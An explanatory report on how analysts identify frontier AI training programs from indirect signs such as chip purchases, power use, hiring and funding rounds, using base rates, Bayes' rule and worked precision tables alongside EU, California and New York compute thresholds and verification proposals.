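# False positives and base rates in identifying frontier AI programs

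## What are analysts looking for, and which signs do they use?

A frontier AI program is an organisation's effort to train AI models at or near the largest scale of its time. Few organisations run one, and governments and independent researchers want to know which. Some programs are public, but others are secret or only partly disclosed, and outsiders have to identify those from indirect signs such as a building with unusual cooling equipment, a large electricity contract, a shipment of chips, or a burst of hiring. An analyst who sees such signs may flag an organisation or site, which means judging that it deserves attention as a possible frontier program.

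Ordinary AI businesses leave the same traces as frontier programs. A company that only runs a chatbot for paying customers also buys chips, recruits machine-learning engineers and fills data centers. If an analyst flags that company as a frontier program, that is a false positive. Because real programs are rare and ordinary businesses that resemble them are common, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags.

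### Training a model and running one

A model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, specialised AI chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts that data well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at a task and adjust the weights towards higher scores. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

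The same machines can train AI models and run them for customers. A few manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think developers could probably convert such chips to training without much effort, and cite a published example involving Amazon's Inferentia chip. A data centre therefore looks much the same whether its chips are pre-training a new leading model or serving an older one to customers.

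Analysts measure the size of a training effort by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is a single arithmetic calculation. These totals are very large, so they are written in powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

### Where the frontier begins

Lawmakers have used training compute to set regulatory thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold on other grounds. Its *General FAQ* explains that a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Many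 models above 10^23 FLOP are not considered frontier models.

California and New York set a training-compute threshold for frontier models ten times higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, repeats the definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

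Both states add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so a developer could cross 10^26 without any single run of that size. The EU's count is wider in that it includes synthetic data generation, in which a model writes material for training another model, according to a recital to the AI Act that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*. Generating that data is inference, so an outsider who measured only the training runs would undercount the legal total.

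The statutes also don't cover quite the same organisations as the word "frontier" does in ordinary use. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, regardless of the size of their models. Both definitions include developers that have begun a training run and intend to pass the threshold, but satellite images can't show that intention.

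The frontier also moves. In 2024 the most powerful systems had taken roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A program of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have ranked with the largest then but might fall well short of them now. It is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The laws allow for this movement by requiring the European Commission to amend its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year from 2027. The California review must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

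The threshold for a frontier program could move up or down. If "frontier" means near the largest run of the day, the threshold rises as companies spend more. If it means large enough to be dangerous, the threshold may fall, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this trend as the main reason enforcement gets harder. The paper compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which set FLOP limits. The outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The proposal with the lowest ban, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a verifier would have to find clusters that nobody would call frontier programs.

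### Who raises the flags

The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, so export-control officials have to decide at the point of sale whether a buyer is what it claims to be. Wasil and colleagues suggest modeling this work on Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks commercial arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

Intelligence agencies can also use informants, intercepted communications and intrusion into computer networks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count national intelligence among six possible layers of verification. A state may be able to use it without anyone's permission, but outsiders have difficulty checking what an agency claims to have found. Baker and colleagues rate its effectiveness as unclear.

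Much of the same work now happens in public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogues large AI data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has identified facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch chose sites that were big and visible enough to confirm from open sources, so the catalogue was not designed to find hidden ones.

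Regulators start with the developers that report themselves. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission, and large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in New York. The hard cases for regulators are organisations that have not reported.

The most demanding user would be the inspectorate of a future treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes its work as an exchange between a Prover, the state that tries to demonstrate compliance, and a Verifier, the state that examines the evidence. The closest working precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to assess what governments have declared about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. A suspicious sign there leads to a visit, but an analyst without a treaty has no inspectors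 to send and must decide on the evidence already available.

### Three questions that analysts run together

An analyst who calls something a frontier program is claiming that a large AI effort exists, that it trains a model rather than only running one, and that the training is at frontier scale. Each claim depends on the one before it.

Verification researchers divide the problem in similar ways. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centers from unauthorised training runs, which may take place in known data centers. Baker and colleagues divide the task further into confirming that no one has hidden data centers, accounting for all use of the known ones, and checking that declared work happened as the developer described it. These divisions are useful because evidence that settles one question often doesn't help with the others.

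The easiest thing to establish from outside is whether a large effort exists, because big facilities have suppliers, neighbours and power lines. It is much harder to tell whether the chips inside are training anything. Harack and colleagues hold that methods a state can use on its own, such as satellite imagery, reveal the broad shape of another state's activities, for instance how much it invests in computing and power, but do not reliably show what the computers are doing. Wasil and colleagues expect that even inspectors inside a data center would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

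Analysts also need to know how long the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, but a single observation, however detailed, covers only a moment. Sites also don't always correspond to programs. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, in which case a frontier program might consist of a dozen unremarkable sites. Conversely, one enormous site may house chips that its owner rents to hundreds of unrelated customers.

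From a news report that a company has bought 50,000 AI chips, an analyst can confidently conclude that a large AI effort exists, but can only guess at the rest, including whether it involves frontier training. Many false positives begin when an analyst has good evidence of a large effort and reports it as evidence of frontier training.

### The signs proposed so far

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the measures in the eight proposals into categories and recorded which proposals include each one. The table gives their counts for measures that could help find or identify a program.

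| Sign or source | Proposals that include it (of 8) | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Cooling equipment, building form, heat |
| Aerial surveillance | 5 | The same features at closer range |
| Power consumption monitoring | 5 | Large, steady electrical loads |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 | Reports from insiders |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 | Informants, leaks, inconsistent accounts |
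| Cyber and signals intelligence | 2 | Communications and network traffic |
| Researcher employment monitoring | 2 | Where known experts work |
| Financial intelligence | 2 | Payments for chips and components |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 | Smuggling and diverted shipments |
| Geophysical sensing | 1 | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions |

Registries come up more often than almost any of these. Seven proposals would record where AI chips are, and six would track chips from the factory. The reason, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while secret data centers may be hard to find. But a registry needs chip makers and owners to cooperate, so it is of little use to an outside analyst.

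The tallies count how many proposals include a measure, not how well it works. Baker and colleagues, one of the six teams that propose satellite surveillance, place satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main layers. The proposals also aren't independent of one another. Aaron Scher co-authored Harack and colleagues' report and is the lead author of both proposals that include researcher employment, so those two are close to one endorsement of that measure.

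The proposals also differ on whether an outsider can monitor energy use without cooperation. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods a state can use unilaterally, because spies might obtain grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which an unfriendly government can refuse.

The financial and staffing measures are narrower than their labels suggest. Scher and Thiergart would use financial intelligence to trace a covert project's spending, especially on raw materials, chips and data center components. Wasil and colleagues would have banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records, which might show a sudden surge in imported processors. For staffing, Scher and Thiergart would not count job advertisements but track the hundreds to thousands of people who know how to contribute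 to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture, and confirm that none of them is working on a secret national project. Koopmanschap and Barten's categories don't cover recruitment drives, fundraising or purchases of training data, although all three are visible from outside and easy to read as signs of ambition.

### Indicators, lookalikes and errors

Most of the entries in the table are dual-use indicators, meaning observable signs that fit both a frontier program and ordinary commercial AI work. (This is narrower than the usual sense in export control, where a "dual-use" item has civilian and military applications.) For example, about 10,000 H100 chips would draw a steady 10 megawatts, but so would many commercial data centers, a cryptocurrency mine, or a paper mill. A candidate that shows a sign for an ordinary reason like these is a lookalike. An insider's report that a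 company is training a particular model is more direct evidence of what the chips are doing, provided that the insider is honest and well placed.

A false positive is a flag on a candidate that is not a frontier program. It can happen even when the analyst reads the evidence correctly. For example, an analyst might correctly identify an unreported data center full of AI chips, but flagging it would be a false positive if the chips turned out to run a translation app.

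A false negative is a real frontier program that nobody flags. Wasil and colleagues list ways a determined state might produce one: buying through shell companies, placing a data center inside a power plant so that its power consumption doesn't stand out, cooling it with a large body of water, or using older chips. Inattention can also cause false negatives. Following up a mistaken flag will often reveal the error, but nobody follows up a site that no one flagged, so the record of past work includes false positives but omits most false negatives. Epoch's catalogue does not list the facilities that house about 85 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, and it can't be used to tell how many of those chips belong to frontier programs.

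## Why are most flags wrong when real programs are rare?

How likely a flag is to be right depends on both the evidence behind it and how many ordinary organisations the analyst examined. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organisations worldwide do enough AI work to attract notice, and that 20 of them run frontier programs. An analyst has a test, perhaps a checklist of chip purchases, power contracts and hiring, that flags 90 percent of the frontier programs. It also flags 10 percent of the other organisations, which is its false-positive rate.

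The test flags 18 of the 20 real programs and 998 of the other 9,980 organisations. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 18 out of 1,016, or 1.8 percent.

The test is still useful. Real frontier programs make up 0.2 percent of all candidates (the base rate), and a flagged organisation is almost nine times as likely to be one as an organisation picked at random. Only two of the 8,984 organisations that the test does not flag are real programs. An analyst with time to investigate a thousand organisations would do well to start with the flagged ones, but it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a probable frontier program.

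The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 organisations when the test improves in different ways.

| Real programs caught | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18 | 998 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 20 | 998 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

Catching more of the real programs hardly improves precision. A test that found all 20 would still have a precision of only 2 percent if it flagged a tenth of everyone else. The wrong flags all come from the 9,980 ordinary organisations, so precision improves much only when the test flags fewer of them. A test that misses half of the real programs can have far better precision than one that catches them all, as the bottom row shows, but then nobody follows up the ten it misses.

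### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting the organisations in each group. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the ratio of real programs to other candidates. In the example, the odds before the analyst runs any test are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499.

The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more often it appears with a real frontier program than without one. The test flags 90 percent of real programs and 10 percent of the rest, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

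odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The flag raises the odds from 1:499 to 9:499. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, so it is 9 / (9 + 499), or 1.8 percent.

By the same formula, the likelihood ratio must be 499 for a flagged organisation to have an even chance of being a frontier program. A test that catches 90 percent of real programs has that ratio only if its false-positive rate is about 0.18 percent, or 18 wrong flags among 9,980 organisations.

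It would be hard to show that a test is that good. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test makes no mistakes in *n* trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show an error rate below about a fifth of a percent, an analyst would therefore have to run the test on some 1,660 organisations known not to be frontier programs without a single wrong flag. A few dozen correct results would be very little evidence of an error rate that low.

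A sign's likelihood ratio does not depend on how striking the sign looks. Suppose that all 20 real programs show a sign, and that 9,000 of the 9,980 other organisations show it too. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so seeing the sign moves the odds that an organisation has a real program only from 1:499 to about 1:450. The analyst learns almost nothing from the sign, even though every real program shows it.

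Much of the confusion comes from reversing a percentage. A test that flags 90 percent of frontier programs does not necessarily produce flags that are 90 percent correct, because the share of correct flags also depends on the base rate. If two analysts use the same test, one on a short list of large AI developers and the other on a national business register, about half of the first analyst's flags can be correct while nearly all of the second's are wrong.

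### The same problem in computer security

Intrusion detection systems, which scan a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in, face the same problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates how accurate such a system would have to be for a hypothetical small office network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in about ten records, so only about 20 records in the million deserve an alarm. If the system recognised all of them and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, about 2 percent would be.

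In the example of the 10,000 organisations, frontier programs are a hundred times as common as the suspicious records in Axelsson's network. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 64 percent of the analyst's flags are therefore correct, compared with 2 percent of the alarms in Axelsson's system. But a security officer can often check an alarm by looking at the machine, which an analyst without inspectors can't do.

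Axelsson also illustrates how people misjudge such cases. If a medical test is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. He writes that this result often surprises people, himself included, and that people generally ignore the base rate when they judge by intuition, which is the base-rate fallacy of his title. He doesn't test this experimentally, so his paper is weak evidence of how often trained analysts make the mistake. The costs are easier to establish. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of how to respond to such alarms, security staff who ignore the base rate act on every signal and bear the cost of a great many false ones.

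People can also overcorrect and stop paying attention to flags. Axelsson reviewed research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most of them would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He was extrapolating, since no one had run such experiments on intrusion detection. If officials reacted similarly to a test for AI programs in which only 1.8 percent of flags were correct, they would give up well before checking all 1,016 flags, and the 18 real programs would go unexamined.

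### How many frontier programs are there?

Epoch AI has the best public count of large training efforts. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025. They come from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Mistral and the oil company Aramco. Epoch puts only two of the models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it calls the Opus estimate speculative. Raising the threshold from the European 10^25 to the American 10^26 cuts the number of known programs from 12 to 2.

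The count of twelve is uncertain. Epoch believes another 22 models fall below 10^25 but could not rule out that they exceed it. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute was known. Aramco's model and Mistral Large are both listed at 1.1 × 10^25, so correcting even a modest overestimate would take either of them off the list. The list also covers only disclosed models, so it leaves out any program that has kept its models secret.

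Regulators' estimates are consistent with these numbers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the developers of systemic-risk models at "a handful of companies". The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would fall under the systemic-risk rules. This was a working assumption about whom the rules ought to cover. They also warned that hundreds of models may soon pass 10^25 FLOP, and asked the Commission to keep the scope narrow.

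In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. Its Federal Register notice (2024) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded those thresholds. At the time, the department thought the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the upper end of its range must have rested mostly on clusters or undisclosed runs. The estimate is now out of date, since Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025 and later models have too.

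The public evidence for 2026 is mostly projections, which count models rather than companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 for 2027 depending on investment. The 33 models on Epoch's list average 2.75 per developer, and at that ratio the 30 projected models would come from about 11 developers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

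A fixed threshold will catch more programs every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also forecasts the count under a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. That count stays roughly level, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch uses the same factor of ten but expects fewer, with 11 such models a year by 2030 in its median scenario and a historical median of 3. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's database of notable models, so the gap comes from how the forecasters extrapolate. The number of frontier models is therefore poorly known even when forecasters agree on the definition.

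Kumar and Manning's reasoning also gives a rough limit on the number of developers at the very top. If the largest training run of a year takes half of all the computing used to train released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. If it takes 5 percent, as many as 20 could have. In their data the share has mostly been between 10 and 50 percent, which suggests a limit of two to ten developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of five of the leading developers.

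Depending on the definition, the number of real programs could be as low as 2 or higher than 20. A fixed threshold of 10^25 will also make flags look more accurate over time, even if detection doesn't improve, because more of the flagged organisations will have passed it. Those organisations will be less likely to be at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

### How many candidates are there?

The other half of the base rate is harder to determine because the analyst has to decide who counts as a candidate. Using AI is far too broad a criterion, since adoption among organisations rose to 88 percent, according to the AI Index (2026), an annual survey of the field. If an analyst ran the 90-and-10 test on a million organisations that use AI, and 20 of them were real programs, the test would produce about 100,000 flags with a precision of 0.018 percent.

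A pool of funded AI companies is smaller and easy to list from investors' databases, but it includes thousands of start-ups that build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. It also omits government laboratories and organisations that can pay for training from other business, such as Google, Meta, Nvidia and Aramco. All four companies appear on Epoch's list. The 10,000 in the example is an illustrative figure for a pool of this general kind, not a measurement.

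The base rate is much higher among developers that already train sizeable models. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the level the Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Dividing the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by that figure gives a base rate of about one in ten, at which a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 would be right about half the time. For the two models above 10^26 FLOP, the base rate is about one in 160, and the same flag would be right about 5 percent of the time. These figures only approximate the odds for organisations, because they count models and one developer can have many.

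The next table applies the 90-and-10 test to pools of different sizes. For the number of real programs, it uses Epoch's count above 10^26, the five developers Epoch tracks, Epoch's count above 10^25, and the 20 from the example.

| Real programs | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 32% |
| 12 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 55% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 16% | 69% |

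*Precision of a test that catches 90 percent of real programs and wrongly flags 10 percent of other candidates.*

The same test's precision ranges from 0.2 to 69 percent, depending on the pool and the definition of "frontier." An analyst who reports a flag without stating both leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

### Why a narrower pool is the cheapest improvement

Cutting the pool from 10,000 to 1,000 while keeping all 20 real programs leaves about 100 wrong flags, and so does cutting the false-positive rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. Lowering the rate that far may require new sensors, informants or inspectors, but an analyst can often shrink the pool using public facts. The Commission's 2024 paper put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. An analyst can remove an independent company that has never had access to that much money,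 and has no wealthy backer, without checking its electricity use.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. For an analyst of AI programs, learning why one flag was wrong may rule out a whole class of candidates. For example, if a flagged site turns out to belong to a company that only rents out chips for short jobs, the analyst may be able to rule out other sites run on the same terms.

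Filters can also miss real programs. To find models above 10^25, Epoch exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six of the seven have models on the final list, a base rate of 86 percent. Epoch also checked other developers more briefly and searched benchmark leaderboards for lesser-known ones, and its final list has 12 developers. An analyst who had stopped at the first seven would have missed half of the developers on the list, including Anthropic.

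A test can't catch a program that the filter has removed. If narrowing the pool to 1,000 loses two of the 20 real programs, the test catches about 16 of the remaining 18, so the analyst misses almost four programs in all, compared with two without the filter. Precision still rises from 1.8 to about 14 percent. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm missing a program would do.

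The candidates that survive a filter are also harder to tell apart. The table assumes that the test wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary organisations in every pool, but a filter that removes small and poor companies leaves the large and rich ones, which look most like frontier programs. If the false-positive rate rises to 50 percent in the pool of 100, precision with 12 real programs falls from 55 to about 20 percent. That is still almost twenty times better than in the pool of 10,000. Some of the benefit of filtering is lost whenever the filter and the test measure the same thing. For example, a test that mainly checks for chips adds little in a pool where every organisation has many chips.

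### Analysts don't pick candidates at random

An experienced analyst might object that no one screens all 10,000 organisations. Analysts examine a company because of a tip, a satellite image or a large purchase order, so the base rate among the cases they see must be far higher than 0.2 percent.

The objection is correct but incomplete, and Bayes' rule can account for it. Whatever brought the company to the analyst's attention was itself a test, with its own likelihood ratio. A first look that keeps all 20 real programs and cuts the other candidates from 9,980 to 980 improves the odds from 1:499 to 1:49, and the analyst should use the new odds from then on. It is harder to judge how good that first look was. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 gives an even chance of a real program only if one candidate in ten is real, which for 20 programs means a pool of 200. An analyst who trusts such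 flags is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that one in ten of the companies they review runs a frontier program.

The analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a site was flagged because of its huge electricity contract, the contract has already raised the odds that the site hosts a real program, so the analyst can't count it again when writing up the case.

Filtering can also make the search harder because it first removes the programs that are easiest to find, the ones that announce themselves. Besides notifying the Commission, most providers of systemic-risk models have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. An official looking for undeclared programs can cross these companies off, which removes real programs from the pool. If 15 of the 20 programs in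 the example are already public, only five remain among 9,980 ordinary organisations. The odds fall to 1 to 1,996, and a flag from the 90-and-10 test would be right less than half a percent of the time.

A regulator can make flags more reliable by narrowing the pool to companies that have not disclosed information. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned copyright and transparency, and they do not imply that the Commission suspects any of the companies of frontier training. But such a list is far smaller than a pool of 10,000. If one of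 30 listed companies were secretly training a frontier model, a flag from the same test would be right about 24 percent of the time.

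## How much do hiring, funding and data purchases reveal?

An analyst can easily track job advertisements, investment rounds and data contracts across thousands of companies at once. A sign's value as evidence depends mostly on how many ordinary companies show it too. If a share *f* of ordinary candidates shows a sign, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*f*, even when every real program shows it. A sign that half of ordinary candidates show can therefore at most double the odds that a candidate is a real program. This limit is useful because surveys sometimes measure *f*, while nobody knows how often undisclosed programs show a sign.

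### Job advertisements

A frontier program needs people to prepare data, write training code and keep thousands of chips running, so it will usually advertise for machine-learning staff. Many other employers do the same. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 5.7 percent of US firms had at least one posting that mentioned AI in November 2025. In Australia, the share was 8.5 percent in early 2026, up from 5.8 percent a year before (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The most that such a posting can reveal falls quickly as the comparison narrows to bigger employers.

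| Ordinary employers used for comparison | Share with an AI posting | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All US firms on Indeed, November 2025 | 5.7% | 17.5 |
| Australian employers, early 2026 | 8.5% | 11.8 |
| US firms in the top third by number of postings, 2025 | 11.1% | 9.0 |
| US firms in the top 1% by number of postings, 2025 | 49.9% | 2.0 |

The ratio of 17.5 comes from a comparison with businesses such as restaurants and plumbing firms. The 10,000 candidates in the earlier example already do enough AI work to attract notice, and nearly all of them will have advertised AI jobs, so the ratio within that pool is close to 1.

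Whether a firm uses AI is an even weaker guide, and survey estimates of how many firms do so differ. The AI Index figure of 88 percent, mentioned earlier, implies a ratio of at most 1.1. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any function during the previous two weeks, and about 17 percent said yes at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. That allows a ratio of up to about 6, but again only in comparison with businesses in general.

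These ceilings are also falling as more job postings mention AI. In the US, the share was 5.9 percent in June 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), up from around one in 25 in January (Axios, *The labor market's surprising bright spot*, 2026). In Britain, it rose from about 2 percent in 2023 to 9.4 percent in June 2026, according to Indeed data reported in The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* (2026). A mention of AI in a British posting could therefore have favoured a frontier employer by up to 50 to 1 in 2023, but by no more than about 11 to 1 now. For software development jobs, where 46.7 percent of postings mention AI, the limit is about 2 to 1.

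Axios reports that researchers at Indeed found about a quarter of job postings that mention AI do so performatively, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Discarding these postings would help, but the rest still include many from employers that want someone to use AI or build a product with it.

### Which jobs separate better?

An analyst looking for a frontier program could read job advertisements instead of counting them. Roles in large-scale pre-training, or in running clusters of thousands of chips, would matter far more than a "machine learning engineer" role. Another analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab found that broad terms such as "AI" far outnumber narrow ones such as "LLM" (large language model) in job postings. That suggests the narrow roles are much rarer among ordinary employers, but nobody appears to have published a count of pre-training or cluster roles across companies,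 so any likelihood ratio for them is a judgment.

A plausible guess is that 80 percent of frontier programs and 5 percent of other AI businesses advertise such roles, a ratio of 16. The ratio would be 40 if the second figure were 2 percent, and 8 if it were 10 percent. The guess about other AI businesses matters most, and it is the one an analyst could check. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. A matching archive for several hundred cloud providers, application companies and trading firms would let an analyst measure the second figure.

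Research roles make up a small part of recruitment even at frontier developers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, compared with 12 and 7 percent for research. OpenAI's 21 chip design roles were 3 percent of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research. OpenAI's mix of openings looks much like that of a fast-growing software company.

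Analysts who rely on very specific signs can also miss real programs. Anthropic had no openings in chip design because it was not developing its own chips, so an analyst who expected every frontier developer to hire chip designers would have missed it. It was hiring a data center mechanical engineer and lawyers to negotiate data center contracts, but a cloud provider might also advertise for those roles.

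Recruiting weapons specialists may also indicate a frontier program. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised for chemical-weapons experts in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before release (*Help wanted*, 2026). Few application companies would need such a person, so the likelihood ratio could be high. But a developer needs these specialists mainly because the public will use its models, and it has usually announced itself by the time it hires them. A secret program with no outside customers could do without them.

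Job listings also reflect hiring plans, which may not be carried out. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten, or none, and that a team with 20 openings may not exist yet. Tracking people avoids some of this problem, but Scher and Thiergart's proposal to follow known experts only works if there are few enough to follow. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports estimates of the number of experts ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. A few dozen of them joining an obscure company would be much stronger evidence of a frontier program than a hundred job listings, although experts also leave to found application companies or work in finance.

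### The size of a funding round

Frontier training costs more than almost any start-up can earn, so a new developer needs outside money. Venture databases record many of these investments, but AI companies now raise so much money that new funding does little to distinguish a frontier developer from other AI companies. International Business Times reported in *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) that AI companies took almost two-thirds of all venture funding in the third quarter of 2026. The research firm CB Insights, which counts differently, put AI at 55 percent of the money and about 2,200 of 6,900 deals, or almost a third, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

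Larger rounds are rarer. CB Insights counted 299 rounds of at least $100 million across all industries in the quarter, about 4 percent of deals. Even if every real program had raised a round that large, the likelihood ratio against funded start-ups in general would be about 23. Many of the 299 companies could have paid for a training run at the European threshold, but having the money doesn't mean they trained a large model.

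Rounds of a billion dollars or more appear to separate companies much better, but most of the companies they flag could still be false positives. In the same quarter, 27 of about 6,000 funded start-ups raised that much, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). Suppose that ten of the 6,000 ran frontier programs and that five of those ten were among the 27. The sign would then appear in half of the real programs and in 22 of the other 5,990 companies, a likelihood ratio of about 136, but only five of the 27 flags, or 19 percent, would be correct. Most of the ratio comes from ruling out small start-ups that no analyst would have suspected.

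Knowing which organisations raised billion-dollar rounds is more informative than the arithmetic. Kommersant and UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026), a Taiwanese report on figures from the accounting firm KPMG, together list 11 organisations that raised at least $1 billion in the quarter. Four develop AI models: OpenAI, Mistral, the Chinese company Moonshot, and Safe Superintelligence. Four others supply computing to other organisations: Crusoe, Nscale, Fluidstack and Firmus. The remaining three are the data-software company Databricks, the defence company Helsing, and Liverpool Football Club.

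Counting all four model developers as frontier programs, which is generous, gives a precision of 36 percent (4 of 11). The 11 are not a random sample, since the reports pick out the largest deals in each region. The databases also disagree about which deals were largest. KPMG's ranking puts Databricks first with $5 billion and Crusoe second with $3.9 billion, so an analyst who relied on it alone would have missed the $10 billion that CB Insights records for OpenAI and the $5 billion it records for Safe Superintelligence.

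### Companies that looked like frontier developers

Waymo, the robotaxi company majority-owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a good example of a company that could be mistaken for a frontier AI developer based on its funding, hiring and data needs. KPMG (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the AI-focused companies that raised at least $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It recruits machine-learning engineers and needs enormous amounts of labelled driving data. But its models drive cars, and Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes none from Waymo.

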